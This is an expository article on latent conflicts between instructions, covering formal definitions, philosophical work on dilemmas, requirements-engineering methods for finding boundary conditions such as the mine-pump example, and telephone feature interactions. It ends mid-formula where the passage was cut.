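# Recognizing latent conflicts between instructions that look compatible

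## What makes a conflict between instructions latent

A latent conflict between instructions is one that their wording does not reveal. Anyone who works for someone else is under several instructions at once, such as the current request, standing office rules, contract requirements, and limits on length or cost. The agent, meaning the person or system carrying them out, can usually follow them all. The conflict appears when a situation arises in which the agent cannot, often one that the author of the instructions never considered. Philosophers have encountered this problem in moral duties and codes of rules, software engineers in the requirements for new systems, and AI developers in the long lists of standing rules they give language models.

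Suppose a company gives its mail assistant two rules: "answer every customer within 24 hours" and "send nothing before legal approval". The rules do not contradict each other as written, and the assistant can obey both when the legal department clears a draft in three hours. But if clearance takes thirty hours, the assistant has to break one of them, either by sending the answer without approval or by sending it late.

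### Conditions, demands and available actions

An instruction has an activation condition, the circumstances in which it applies, and a demand, what the agent must then do or avoid. The 24-hour rule applies when a customer writes, and its demand is that the assistant answer within a day. The approval rule applies when the assistant has something to send, and its demand is that the assistant hold the message until the lawyers clear it. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) similarly divides the OpenAI Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, into 405 rules, each with a precondition and a postcondition.

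Instructions are jointly satisfiable in a given situation when at least one course of action open to the agent there meets the demands of all the instructions that apply. Let $P_i(s)$ mean that the activation condition of instruction $i$ holds in situation $s$, let $A(s)$ be the courses of action available in $s$, and let $Q_i(s,a)$ mean that course $a$ meets the demand of instruction $i$. A set of instructions contains a conflict if

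$$\exists\, s \text{ reachable such that } \neg\exists\, a \in A(s)\ \ \forall i\ \bigl(P_i(s) \rightarrow Q_i(s,a)\bigr).$$

A concrete situation of this kind is a witness to the conflict. For the mail assistant, a witness is a complaint that arrives on Monday at nine, followed by a clearance on Tuesday at three in the afternoon.

The same two instructions may or may not conflict, depending on which situations are "reachable" and which actions are "available". If the legal department always clears drafts within an hour, no witness exists and the rules do not conflict. If the lawyers have cleared a one-line acknowledgement in advance, and the company accepts it as an answer, the assistant can follow both rules even when full clearance takes thirty hours.

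In software engineering, Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov (2003) point out in *Requirements Interaction Management* that whether two requirements conflict can depend on assumptions about the system's environment. An analyst can therefore look for a condition that would make them conflict and ask how likely it is. Requirements engineers call the formal version of this a boundary condition. The paper's example is the Airbus A320. Pilots must not brake in the air and must brake on landing, so the software enabled the brakes only once the wheels registered the aircraft's full weight. When a Lufthansa crew landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in high winds, the wheels did not register the full weight. Brakes, spoilers and reverse thrust stayed off for up to nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring and killing people.

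Waiting does not avoid the conflict either. *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules* (Hamblin, 1972) defines a "quandary" as a situation in which everything a person can do, including doing nothing, breaks some rule. At hour 24, the mail assistant's silence itself breaks a rule. Keeping both rules may become impossible well before that. If the legal office shuts for the weekend at hour 20, the assistant has broken nothing yet, but it can no longer keep both rules. This is why the definition refers to courses of action rather than single acts. Hamblin's example is a soldier who promises to meet his girlfriend at six and whose commanding officer then orders him back to his unit by five. Hamblin considers whether the fault lies with the order or with the promise, since the soldier knew he might be recalled. An assistant that waits nineteen hours before showing a draft to the lawyers could be faulted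 in the same way.

Some conflicts need no such story. Hamblin also describes a parking lot with two signs, one telling drivers to leave their keys in the dash and the other telling them to remove the ignition key. That is a surface contradiction, visible from the wording alone, like "exactly five sentences" and "at least ten sentences". Researchers who build test material for AI systems often want this kind. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives "use markdown" against "do not use any markdown" as an example of a good conflict. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) forbids subtle conflicts in its recipe for test pairs, and its model is an order to output the number 1 paired with an order to output the number 2. Such pairs are easy to build and score, but a careful author would have caught them by rereading.

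### Why rereading is not enough

Two instructions can look compatible because they conflict only in certain circumstances, as with the slow lawyers. *FCP* (2026), a paper on checking what language models produce against formal rules, describes such a case in an online store's returns assistant. One rule requires the assistant to hand a customer over to a human immediately on request, and another requires it to ask whether there is anything else before ending the conversation. The rules conflict if the customer presses the "Talk to a human" button in the first turn. An author who pictures an ordinary conversation, with the request coming somewhere in the middle, has no reason to notice the conflict.

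Other conflicts hold whenever the instructions apply, but are hidden because seeing them takes arithmetic or background knowledge. "Give each of the seven regions a paragraph of at least 100 words" and "keep the report under 600 words" are impossible together, because the seven paragraphs need at least 700 words. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark of instructions given to models in combination, lists among its logical impossibilities a reply in JSON (a strict format for structured data) paired with any instruction to use markdown formatting. The phrase "reply in JSON" doesn't itself rule out a heading, so a reader has to know what JSON allows to see the conflict.

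Conflicts are harder to see when every pair of instructions is compatible. Suppose someone asks a travel agent for two hotel nights, a flight, and a total of no more than 300. Rooms cost at least 120 a night and flights at least 100. The hotel or the flight alone can fit the budget, and the two can be booked together if the budget is ignored. But the agent cannot meet all three requests, because the hotel and flight together cost at least 340. The requests form a minimal conflicting set, meaning that the agent cannot satisfy all of them but could satisfy the rest if the traveller gave up any one. If the traveller also asks the agent to send the itinerary to a colleague, the four requests still conflict, but the set is no longer minimal, because dropping the fourth does not resolve the conflict. A minimal set helps the traveller see exactly which requests are involved and that raising the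 budget by 40 might be enough. A long list of instructions can contain several such sets, and resolving one may leave another.

Lastly, a conflict may depend on a fact that is not in the instructions and that the agent learns only by starting work. The travel agent may not know the prices before looking them up. The mail assistant may submit its draft at ten in the morning and get an automatic reply saying that the only lawyer is away until Thursday. Xie and colleagues found such a conflict in the OpenAI Model Spec. One principle is that the model should change only what the user asked it to change, and another is that code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. A user pastes in some code, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code back. If the code contains a syntax error, which no one could know without reading the code, the model must either leave the error in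 or make a change the user did not ask for.

A conflict can be hidden by any combination of these factors. To see the one in the budget example, someone must do arithmetic, consider a third instruction, and look up prices.

Checking every combination of instructions quickly becomes a lot of work. A reader who checks 40 instructions two at a time has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs to consider, and would still miss the conflict between the hotel, the flight and the budget, which only appears when all three are considered together. Checking three at a time means 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. The 405 rules that Xie and colleagues extracted give more than 80,000 pairs, nearly all of them about unrelated behaviour, and about eleven million triples.

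These counts describe the work of comparing instructions by hand, and they overstate the difficulty in one respect. If a single course of action satisfies all 40 instructions in some situation, it also satisfies every pair and triple among them, so the smaller comparisons are unnecessary for that situation. Other situations still need checking. If each instruction can be active or dormant independently of the others, 40 instructions allow 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, a little over a trillion. Most will never occur, and the hard part is identifying the few that will before the agent encounters one.

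### Ambiguity, trade-offs, rankings and attacks

Several other problems, such as ambiguity, look like latent conflict but call for a different response. An ambiguous instruction has more than one reading, and the agent needs to know which one its author meant. For example, "answer" might mean a full reply or an acknowledgement. Once the company says which, the assistant may be able to keep both rules. In a conflict, the instructions can be clear and still impossible to follow together, so somebody has to change or waive one. *FCP* therefore counts the two separately. The study planted one conflict and five ambiguities in its returns assistant's eleven rules.

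An unclear word can produce a conflict between instructions. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 twelve coding rules. One told them to preserve the numeric type of the input, so that a function given 3.5 should return 29.75. Another told them to raise an error on invalid input, including "type violations". With the first rule alone, both models wrote code that returned 29.75. With all twelve, both treated a decimal number as a type violation, and their code raised an error. Deleting the invalid-input rule brought 29.75 back, but deleting any one of the other ten did not. The two rules conflict only if 3.5 counts as a type violation. Mitsui then asked the models to identify, from the texts, which existing rules conflicted with the type rule, and neither named the invalid-input rule in five attempts. One conflict doesn't establish a rate, but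 in this case the wording gave little sign of the problem because the two rules share no vocabulary, while running the code revealed it immediately.

Opposing preferences, such as "be brief" and "be thorough", conflict only when someone turns them into limits that no reply can meet. Otherwise the agent can choose a point between them, and a reasonable reply can honour both to some degree. An agent's failure to follow two instructions does not prove that they conflict, either. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports a success rate of zero for "exactly 5 bullets" combined with a section on assumptions, although a reply could satisfy both. The benchmark counts such pairs separately from its 15 logical impossibilities.

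A known ranking settles a conflict in advance. If the company has said that legal approval outranks speed, the assistant waits for approval. Hamblin saw nothing logically special in a ranking, which he treated as shorthand for a proviso ("unless a higher rule forbids it") that a careful author could have written into the lower rule to narrow its activation condition. Xie and colleagues accordingly look for inconsistencies only between rules of equal authority.

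Attacks also use incompatible instructions. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts that build up innocently in conversation, as when a user asks for email summaries without senders' names and later asks who sent one, from prompts designed to set a model's helpfulness against its safety rules. An agent given a prompt designed this way has to recognise that it has no obligation to follow the instruction. In a latent conflict, all the instructions come from people entitled to give them, and nobody wanted them to conflict.

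### Consistent rules and actual dilemmas

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that a set of rules can land an agent in such a position and still be consistent. Moral theorists as different as Kant, Mill and Ross had tried to show that their systems allow no genuine dilemmas. McConnell suggests in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988) that they did so in part because they feared that a theory with dilemmas would be inconsistent. Marcus took her standard from logic, where a set of sentences is consistent if some possible world makes all of them true. By analogy, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where they are "all obeyable in all circumstances in that world". The mail assistant's rules meet this standard because there could be a world where lawyers are always prompt, even though the rules produce a dilemma in a world where lawyers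 are slow.

Marcus chose "obeyable" over "obeyed" deliberately. In the passage that Payette (2018) quotes in *Normative Inconsistency*, she wants to distinguish two ways a person can fail to do what a rule requires: through weakness of will, or because circumstances prevent anyone from meeting both obligations. The same distinction applies to a software agent that misses a deadline, which may have been careless or may have had no way to meet it.

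McConnell accepts the argument but doubts that it helps. A defence attorney must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. The attorney can do both in a world where clients never lie under oath. McConnell writes that knowing this is "no comfort" to an attorney whose client has just lied. The attorney needs guidance on what to do, and consistency in Marcus's sense does not supply it. The test is even weaker for someone writing instructions. Taken literally, it passes even Hamblin's two parking signs, because neither sign is disobeyed in a world where nobody parks.

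Hamblin's grades of "quandary-freedom" are more useful here because they describe how easily people can avoid quandaries. The weakest grade requires only that everyone could act so that no quandary arises. The assistant's two rules meet only this grade, since a slow legal department can force the assistant into a quandary whatever it does. Suppose the company adds deadlines, so that the assistant must submit a draft within two hours and the lawyers must clear a version of it within twenty hours. A quandary can then arise only if somebody has already broken a rule, and Hamblin calls this grade legislative. The highest grade, absolute, requires that no quandary arise under any circumstances, even after someone breaks a rule. The company could reach it by rewriting the first rule as "answer within 24 hours of legal approval". This would remove the clash, but the company would no longer be promising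 customers an answer within a day.

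## Goals that clash only in some circumstances: formal methods in requirements engineering

Hamblin's remedies help once somebody knows that two rules can clash. Requirements engineers, who settle what a system must do before anyone builds it, want to find the clash early. In *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) gave them a definition that a computer can use to search for such clashes. They distinguish goals, which are instructions to the system, from domain properties, which are facts about the world around it. Goals diverge when the system could meet them all in some histories, but not if a further condition, called the boundary condition, comes true.

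The field's stock example is a controller for a pump in a mine. Water collects in the mine, so the pump must run when the water is high. Methane also collects there, and a running pump could ignite it, so the pump must stop when methane is present. The controller can meet both goals on most days, but not when the water is high and methane is present.

### The mine pump in formulas

Engineers write such goals in linear temporal logic, which describes histories, meaning sequences of moments that never end. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), the logic needs three symbols here. □f means that f holds now and at every later moment, ◇f means that f holds now or at some later moment, and ○f means that f holds at the next moment. Let h stand for high water, m for methane and p for a running pump. The two goals and one domain property are then

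$$G_1:\ \Box(m \rightarrow \bigcirc\neg p) \qquad G_2:\ \Box(h \rightarrow \bigcirc p)$$

$$Dom:\ \Box\bigl((p \land \bigcirc p) \rightarrow \bigcirc\bigcirc\neg h\bigr)$$

The domain property means that if the pump runs for two moments in a row, the water is no longer high at the moment after. An ordinary consistency check finds nothing wrong with these formulas, because a history in which the water never rises can satisfy all three. The candidate boundary condition is "at some time, high water and methane together":

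$$B:\ \Diamond(h \land m)$$

It has to pass three tests. The first is inconsistency: no history may satisfy the domain properties, all the goals and B.

$$Dom \land G_1 \land \dots \land G_n \land B \models \text{false}$$

When the water is high and methane is present, $G_1$ requires the pump to be off at the next moment and $G_2$ requires it to be on. No history can satisfy both goals, so B passes.

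The second test, minimality, requires that dropping any one goal make B possible again.

$$Dom \land \bigwedge_{j \neq i} G_j \land B \not\models \text{false} \quad \text{for each } i$$

If $G_1$ is dropped, the controller can run the pump for a moment and the water can fall; if $G_2$ is dropped, it can leave the pump off. B passes again, and the two goals form a minimal conflicting set whenever B holds. This test rejects conditions that could never occur and conditions that only describe a violation of one goal. For example, "methane is present and the pump runs" fails because it contradicts $G_1$ even without $G_2$.

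The last test is non-triviality. B must not be the negation of the goals taken together.

$$B \not\equiv \neg(G_1 \land \dots \land G_n)$$

Without this test, "the controller breaks one of its goals" would count as an explanation of why it cannot keep them. B passes this test too, because the controller can break a goal while B is false, as it does when the water is high, the air is clean and the pump fails to start.

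Van Lamsweerde's later *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* uses a different third test, feasibility, which requires that the environment be able to bring about the boundary condition B. The mine example passes because a mine can produce water and gas together. The same account treats goals that clash in all circumstances as the special case in which B is "true".

### Searching for boundary conditions

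An engineer can derive a boundary condition by working backwards from the failure of one goal, a procedure called regression. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a journal with two goals: authors must never learn who reviewed their paper, and they must receive each report exactly as the reviewer wrote it. The engineer supposes that an author does learn the reviewer's name and looks for what could cause that. One domain property is that an author who receives an identifiable report will work out who wrote it. Another is that typical French errors in the English make a report identifiable if its writer is the only well-known French expert in the field. Together, these properties give the boundary condition that the journal forwards an unaltered report by that expert. Neither goal mentions nationality. Regression finds the clash only because someone recorded the fact about French reviewers,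 and it would miss a clash that depended on an unrecorded fact.

The 1998 paper also offered a shortcut in the form of three fixed patterns with ready-made boundary conditions. The most useful for standing rules is the "Achieve-Avoid" pattern:

$$\Box(P \rightarrow \Diamond Q), \qquad \Box(R \rightarrow \Box\neg S), \qquad \Box(Q \rightarrow S)$$

The first formula requires Q to follow P eventually, and the second rules out S permanently once R has happened. The third is the domain property that Q cannot happen without S. The pattern's boundary condition is ◇(P ∧ R). Suppose the mail assistant must eventually answer every customer who writes, and must never again message a customer who withdraws consent. Answering means sending a message, so the rules clash when a customer asks a question and withdraws consent in the same email. They also clash when a customer withdraws on Monday and writes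 on Tuesday, but an engineer who relied on the pattern would miss that case, because its formula covers only events that happen at the same moment.

In *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (2016), Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues introduced a method that is not limited to fixed patterns. It builds a tableau, a graph of all the ways to make a formula true. The program splits each formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next moment on. □f becomes "f now, and □f from the next moment", while ◇f creates two branches, "f now" and "◇f from the next moment". The program then deletes every node that contains a contradiction and every node from which a required event can never be reached. If nothing remains, the goals contradict each other. Otherwise, the remaining graph covers every history that satisfies the goals, and the program looks for ways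 a history could leave it. It follows each loop-free path and writes a formula for a step from that path into the deleted part. For goals that require an event, it also describes the paths on which the event never happens. It then puts each formula in a general form, such as "at some time, this happens", and uses a solver to test it for inconsistency and minimality. For non-triviality, it checks only that the formula is not written as the negation of the goals.

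The method took 0.8 seconds on an elevator controller and 11.7 seconds on five goals from the London Ambulance Service. The ambulance result was hard to read, with 42 basic statements joined by 58 logical operators. The method can also miss boundary conditions. For example, the goals "p holds at every moment after the first" and "p fails at some time" clash if p holds at the first moment, so the boundary condition is p. The program never generates this condition, because every formula it builds contains a temporal symbol.

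Building the tableau is the slow part. *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) avoids it by generating formulas and testing them. The program starts with every piece of the goals and domain properties, plus the negation of each piece. It joins two formulas or swaps parts between them, and makes random changes such as replacing □ with ◇. It gives each formula 1 point for inconsistency, up to 1 for minimality (a share for each goal whose removal ends the inconsistency), 0.5 for non-triviality, and a small bonus for being short. It keeps the highest-scoring formulas for the next round.

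The team ran this ten times on each of 16 specifications and found at least one boundary condition for every specification, though not in every run. The mine pump specification took two seconds on average. The largest specification, for AMBA, a standard for communication between parts of a chip, had 21 goals and six domain properties. Six of its ten runs succeeded, taking about two hours on average to find a first condition. The tableau method exceeded a three-hour limit on AMBA and five other specifications.

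Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, noticed that boundary conditions tend to resemble one another. For the mine pump, □(h ∧ m) and ◇(h ∧ m) differ by one symbol. In most of the 16 specifications, more than 70% of the known conditions were within three edits of another. Their program therefore searches near the conditions it has already found. It starts from the negation of all the goals, which fails only the non-triviality test. At each step it makes up to 50 variants through small random edits and moves to the highest-scoring one, avoiding the last few formulas it visited. The table gives the average number of boundary conditions found per run for six of the specifications.

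| Specification | Symbols in all formulas | Tableau, 3 hours | Genetic search, 1 hour | Local search, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP network protocol | 14 | 2 | 80 | 10,335 |
| Mine pump | 21 | none | 75 | 27,112 |
| Cash machine | 22 | 3 | 99 | 8,774 |
| Load balancer | 85 | none | none | 88 |
| Lift controller | 124 | none | none | 17 |
| AMBA | 415 | none | none | none |

These comparisons depend on the set-up. The tableau method failed on the mine pump here, although Degiovanni's group had reported a result in nine seconds. All three methods failed on AMBA because testing a single candidate takes up to 24 calls to the solver, 21 of them for minimality, and each call involves a very large formula. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of goals, even when only two of them clash.

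### Formulas that pass the tests without describing a clash

The mine pump has one obvious problem, so 27,112 boundary conditions is a strange result. Many are restatements or special cases of one another. Degiovanni and colleagues had already proposed keeping only the most general ones, which cut their largest mine-pump set from 53 to 9. But Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, found a deeper fault in those that remained. One of the formulas covers five situations, all of which begin with high water, no methane and a running pump. In four of them, the pump is off at the next moment, so the controller violates $G_2$ although nothing forces it to. Only the fifth, in which the pump keeps running and methane then appears while the water is still high, contains the clash. The formula still passes minimality because, for each goal dropped,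 only one of the five situations has to become possible.

The fault comes from the definition of a boundary condition. A witness is a situation in which no course of action satisfies all the instructions, so it doesn't specify what the agent does. A boundary condition can describe the pump as well as the water and gas, so it can include the controller's own disobedience among the circumstances.

The early results show how easily this happens. In the 2016 paper's worked example, the pump reacts within the same moment as the sensors, and the tableau yields this candidate:

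$$\Diamond\bigl((\neg h \land m \land p) \lor (h \land (m \lor \neg p))\bigr)$$

The condition for the pump simplifies to "at some time, methane is present and the pump is on, or the water is high and the pump is off", which is exactly the negation of the two goals, though it looks more informative. The non-triviality test should have rejected it, but the program only compared how the formulas were written. The paper's conditions for its elevator and for a railway crossing also reduce to the plain negation of the goals. The elevator has only one goal, so it has no second goal to clash with. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, call a condition that defeats a single goal an obstacle. At the crossing, the goals are to avoid collisions and to close the gate when a train approaches, and cars can enter only through an open gate. A gate that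 never opens satisfies both goals, unless a car and a train are already on the crossing at the start.

Luo and colleagues propose a finer way to remove duplicates. Given two boundary conditions, their program removes from the second the situations that the first describes, then checks whether what remains still passes the tests. If it does not, the first covers the second, and the engineer needs to see only the first. For the mine pump, this method reduced the number of conditions from an average of 41 to 1.4, while keeping only the most general ones left 4.5. In the run that they print in full, the only condition left was ◇(h ∧ m).

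A faster version excludes each condition as soon as the search finds it, and stops when a check proves that no others are possible. In all ten mine-pump runs, it stopped after one condition. That condition cannot have been ◇(h ∧ m). Even if high water and methane never occur together, the pump can still violate $G_2$ alone by failing to start in high water, or $G_1$ alone by running in methane, and these two possibilities would make the check fail. The method had found a formula broad enough to include cases where the pump violates a goal it could have met, which is less useful to an engineer than the slower method's answer.

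The usual repair for the mine pump shows the same problem. It weakens $G_2$ so that the pump has to start only when the water is high and there is no methane:

$$G_2':\ \Box\bigl((h \land \neg m) \rightarrow \bigcirc p\bigr)$$

A controller can now satisfy both goals, whatever the mine does, by running the pump at the next moment exactly when the water is high and the air is clean. Degiovanni and colleagues still found 43 further boundary conditions for the repaired goals, and wrote that these would demand more attention and refinement. But the inconsistency test guarantees that none of the 43 can occur while both goals hold. They can arise only if the pump has departed from this rule, so they do not show that the repaired goals can force a controller to violate one of them.

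### Satisfiable goals that no system can guarantee

◇(h ∧ m) differs from the other formula in that the controller cannot prevent it. Degiovanni and colleagues checked this with Ratsy, a tool that tries to construct a controller for a given goal. Ratsy determined that no controller can always keep high water and methane from coinciding, but it did find one that avoids the formula with the five situations. A requirements engineer can use this check to distinguish a conflict the controller cannot avoid from a description of misbehaviour.

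Ratsy tests whether goals are realizable. Goals are satisfiable if at least one history meets them. They are realizable if the system has a strategy that chooses each action based on what it has observed so far and meets the goals whatever the environment does. The original mine-pump goals are satisfiable but not realizable. A history that meets them may depend on something outside the controller's power, such as the mine staying dry.

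A single instruction can have the same defect. Let g mean that the system grants access now, and r that a request arrives:

$$\Box(g \leftrightarrow \bigcirc r)$$

Suppose a system must grant access at one step if and only if a request arrives at the next. Many sequences of events satisfy this instruction, including one with no requests and no grants. But a system that cannot see the future cannot guarantee that it will comply, because it might grant access when no request follows or refuse when one does. An office worker told to book a room on Monday if and only if the client asks for it on Tuesday would have the same problem.

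When water and methane coincide in the mine, both of the pump controller's options are wrong, whereas with the room, one of the two options will turn out to have been right, but the worker cannot know which. So an analyst who checks complete histories one at a time for one in which no action would have worked will never find a problem with the room. Van Lamsweerde lists the need to know future values as one of five reasons why a component may be unable to guarantee a goal. Others are that it cannot observe something the goal mentions, or cannot control something the goal restricts. All three can turn up in ordinary instructions. For example, a worker without access to the customer's calendar could easily obey "Never email a customer who is on holiday" by luck, but could guarantee it only by sending no email at all.

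### Ranking conflicts and repairing them

An engineer with several boundary conditions has to decide which to deal with first. One automated method estimates how likely each is by counting histories:

$$L(B) = \frac{\#(Dom \land B,\ k)}{\#(Dom,\ k)}$$

The denominator is the number of histories of length k that the domain properties allow, and the numerator is the number of those in which B comes true. The formula treats every history as equally likely, so unless the domain properties imply otherwise, it assumes that methane is as likely to be present as absent at any moment. That isn't true of any working mine, and an engineer who has real frequencies would get a better estimate by using them.

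Formulas that include disobedience distort the ranking further. Luo and colleagues found that the condition with five situations ranked above ◇(h ∧ m). Removing the four situations of plain disobedience reversed the order, so an engineer who followed the first ranking would have started with the wrong problem.

Repair was the last stage to be automated. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) takes a set of goals with known boundary conditions and searches for small changes to the goals. A candidate repair must be consistent with the domain properties and compatible with the boundary conditions. It should also stay close to the original, both in its wording and in the histories it allows. ACoRe produced repairs for all 25 specifications in the team's tests. Engineers had written eight repairs by hand for some of these specifications, and ACoRe's genetic searches found repairs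 similar to three of them.

For the mine pump, ACoRe can produce both of the repairs that engineers had proposed. One is $G_2'$, which leaves the pump off when there is methane and accepts the risk of flooding. The other weakens $G_1$ so that methane stops the pump only when the water is not high, which keeps the mine dry but runs the pump in explosive gas. The two repairs are symmetric as formulas, and closeness to the original gives no reason to prefer either, so someone who understands the danger of a methane explosion has to choose between them.

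ACoRe's standard for a successful repair is also weak. It requires only that the boundary condition and the new goals hold together in at least one history. Suppose an engineer changed $G_2$ to "if the water is high and the pump is already running, keep it running". The change would count as a resolution because high water and methane could now occur together without conflict while the pump was off. But if the pump were running when the methane arrived, the controller still could not satisfy both goals. Checking realizability after the repair would reveal this problem.

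Sometimes the choice between goals is easy once the clash is visible. Van Lamsweerde describes two requirements for the San Francisco area's BART trains. For safety, the commanded speed could exceed the train's actual speed only by a margin that depended on the distance to the next obstacle. For comfort, it had to exceed the actual speed by more than 7 miles per hour. The two requirements clash whenever the safety margin is 7 miles per hour or less. Van Lamsweerde keeps the safety goal and waives the comfort goal in those circumstances. Other options are to prevent the boundary condition from arising, or to let the goals lapse and restore them afterwards. The journal, for example, could avoid sending a paper to the field's only French expert, or let an editor correct the English.

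### Rules for robots

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng et al., 2024) applies satisfiability checking to the social, legal and ethical rules that robots should follow. Such rules often contain latent conflicts because each protects a different interest. Suppose a care robot must call for help within five minutes of a patient's fall, and must not contact anyone without the patient's consent. Checking whether the rules are satisfiable does not reveal the conflict, because a history without falls satisfies both. To find it, the engineer fixes the circumstances by adding "a patient has fallen and refuses consent" to the rules, then uses a solver to check whether any continuation obeys them all. None does, which gives the care team a specific case they can discuss without reading any logic.

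A natural way to fix the conflict is to add an exception, such as "unless the patient is unconscious" or "unless the injury looks serious". Each exception narrows an activation condition, just as "and there is no methane" does in the mine. It can also create new combinations, so the engineer has to run the check again. The solver can show that the rules leave no permitted action, but the people responsible for the patient have to decide whether consent should outweigh medical help. Researchers have begun to run similar checks on the prompts of AI agents.

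### How much of this reaches real requirements

One objection to these methods is that few real requirements are ever formalized. Most are sentences in a document, and nobody will translate hundreds of them into temporal logic to find a few clashes. Researchers compare their search methods on 16 small specifications, with 1 to 21 goals each, most of which come from the research literature or a competition for synthesis tools. These experiments show that a program can search formulas that someone has already written, but not that a company would find it worthwhile to write them.

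Van Lamsweerde's method, developed over more than fifteen years and used in several industrial projects, uses logic only where it is needed. The BART clash takes two inequalities, and the mine pump takes three short formulas. An engineer can formalize only the goals that control the same pump, door or payment, and leave the rest in prose. This is most attractive where a late discovery is expensive. Van Lamsweerde cites an estimate by the software engineer Barry Boehm that correcting a requirements error late can cost up to 200 times as much as correcting it while the requirements are being written.

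Some of the benefit is available without formal logic. A reader who knows the Achieve-Avoid pattern can go through a list of rules and ask, for each promise, whether keeping it involves something that another rule forbids. The three tests also work as questions in a meeting. Can anybody describe a case in which these rules cannot all be followed? Would dropping any one of them solve the problem? Is the case more than somebody failing to do their job? The last question would have ruled out many of the formulas that the search programs produced.

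Partial formalization can miss clashes, because the engineer chooses which rules to translate before knowing where the clashes are, and a rule left in prose cannot appear in any boundary condition. Translation also requires decisions that the original sentence left open. "The pump must be off when methane is detected" does not specify whether the pump has to stop at once or by the next moment, and the 2016 paper uses one reading in its formulas and the other in its worked tableau. Language models can now do much of the translating, but somebody still has to check that each formula means what the original writer intended.

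## Features that work alone and fail together: detection before and during operation

A requirements engineer usually has all the goals for a pump or a train in one place. Telephone companies had a harder problem, because separate teams, and later separate firms, wrote the services that ran on one network. Once computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, companies could sell extras such as call forwarding and voice mail, which engineers call features. Each feature is a standing instruction to the network for handling a certain kind of call. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes what another does. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) reviews a decade of research on the subject and points out that engineers usually develop and test features in isolation, so two features can each pass every test and still fail together.

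### A blocked number reached by forwarding

Call screening blocks outgoing calls to numbers on a list. Call forwarding sends a subscriber's incoming calls to another number. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe the standard clash between the two features. User A has put C's number on a screening list, and user B forwards all calls to C. When A dials B, the screening feature lets the call through because B's number is not on the list. B's forwarding feature then redirects the call to C, connecting A to the number that A's line was supposed to block.

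Neither feature is faulty, but the network breaks A's instruction if it completes the call and B's if it refuses. Nobody has been careless, since A cannot see where B forwards calls and B cannot see A's list.

*Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) shows that the order in which a network screens and forwards calls can determine whether a block works. Suppose parents block a number, and their teenager sets the family phone to forward calls to that number and then dials the family's own number. If the network screens first, it allows the call to the family's number and then forwards it to the blocked one. If it forwards first, it screens the final destination and stops the call, as the parents wanted.

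Suppose another subscriber, who has blocked all long-distance calls from home, stays with a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards calls there. With the order reversed, the network replaces the home number with the friend's for each incoming call, finds that the new number is long-distance, and blocks the call, so the subscriber receives no calls.

Bredereke traces both failures to the phrase "called user". In a network without forwarding, the number a caller dials always belongs to the phone that rings, so the designer of a screening feature has no reason to say which one it should check. With forwarding, the two can differ. Changing the order only replaces one meaning with the other for every call, but the two households need different meanings. Bredereke proposes building screening, and every other service that depends on who is being called, on top of forwarding and its wider notion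 of a called user. Even then, the designer needs more than the destination to tell these two cases apart, because both involve a call forwarded from the home line to a blocked number. One difference is that the teenager's call starts inside the house and the other starts outside.

### Competing treatments of a busy line

Two features can clash because the same event activates both. Call waiting alerts a subscriber to a second caller during a call, while forward-on-busy sends that caller to another number. If a subscriber has both features, the network cannot carry out both when the second call arrives.

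In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, Reiff-Marganiec (2002) distinguishes such shared triggers from sequences in which one feature's response sets off another. Zave (1999) gives an example of a sequence in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*. Call blocking plays a ringing tone to an unwelcome caller without ringing any phone. Voice mail then registers an unanswered call and invites the caller to leave a message.

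A ranking can settle which feature handles a busy line. In Zave's scheme, each treatment of a busy line has an action, a condition and a priority, and the network applies only the highest-priority treatment whose condition holds. If forwarding to an assistant outranks voice mail, the assistant's phone rings and voice mail does nothing, although by its own description it should answer. Without the ranking, an engineer who added forwarding would have to change voice mail's condition from "the line is busy" to "the line is busy and forwarding is off", and make a similar change to every other treatment that forwarding should override. The network in effect adds Hamblin's provisos automatically. This works because one subscriber owns all the features on the line and can rank them, whereas A and B have no shared ranking of screening and forwarding.

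Other clashes arise because dozens of services share a telephone's twelve buttons, hook switch and few tones. One calling-card service let customers press "#" to end a call and start another on the same card. Voice mail systems also used "#" to let owners identify themselves, so a traveller who used the card to check voice mail could cut off the call by trying to log in. Bredereke's card company solved this by requiring customers to hold "#" for at least two seconds. This in effect added a button and let both services work, but ordinary telephones do not allow enough such signals for every service.

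### Searching before release

Calder and colleagues divide the research into design methods, formal analysis before release, and detection in the running network. They counted about two papers on design and four on formal analysis for every one on run-time detection.

Some design methods restrict how engineers can combine features, so that only safe arrangements are possible. Others filter the combinations to find the few that deserve close study. Kolberg and Magill's filter needs very little information about each service: the connection before it acts, the connection afterwards, and whose line triggers it. For the standard case, with the triggering user in brackets, the descriptions are

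$$\text{Forwarding (B)}:\ (A \to B) \Rightarrow (A \to C)$$

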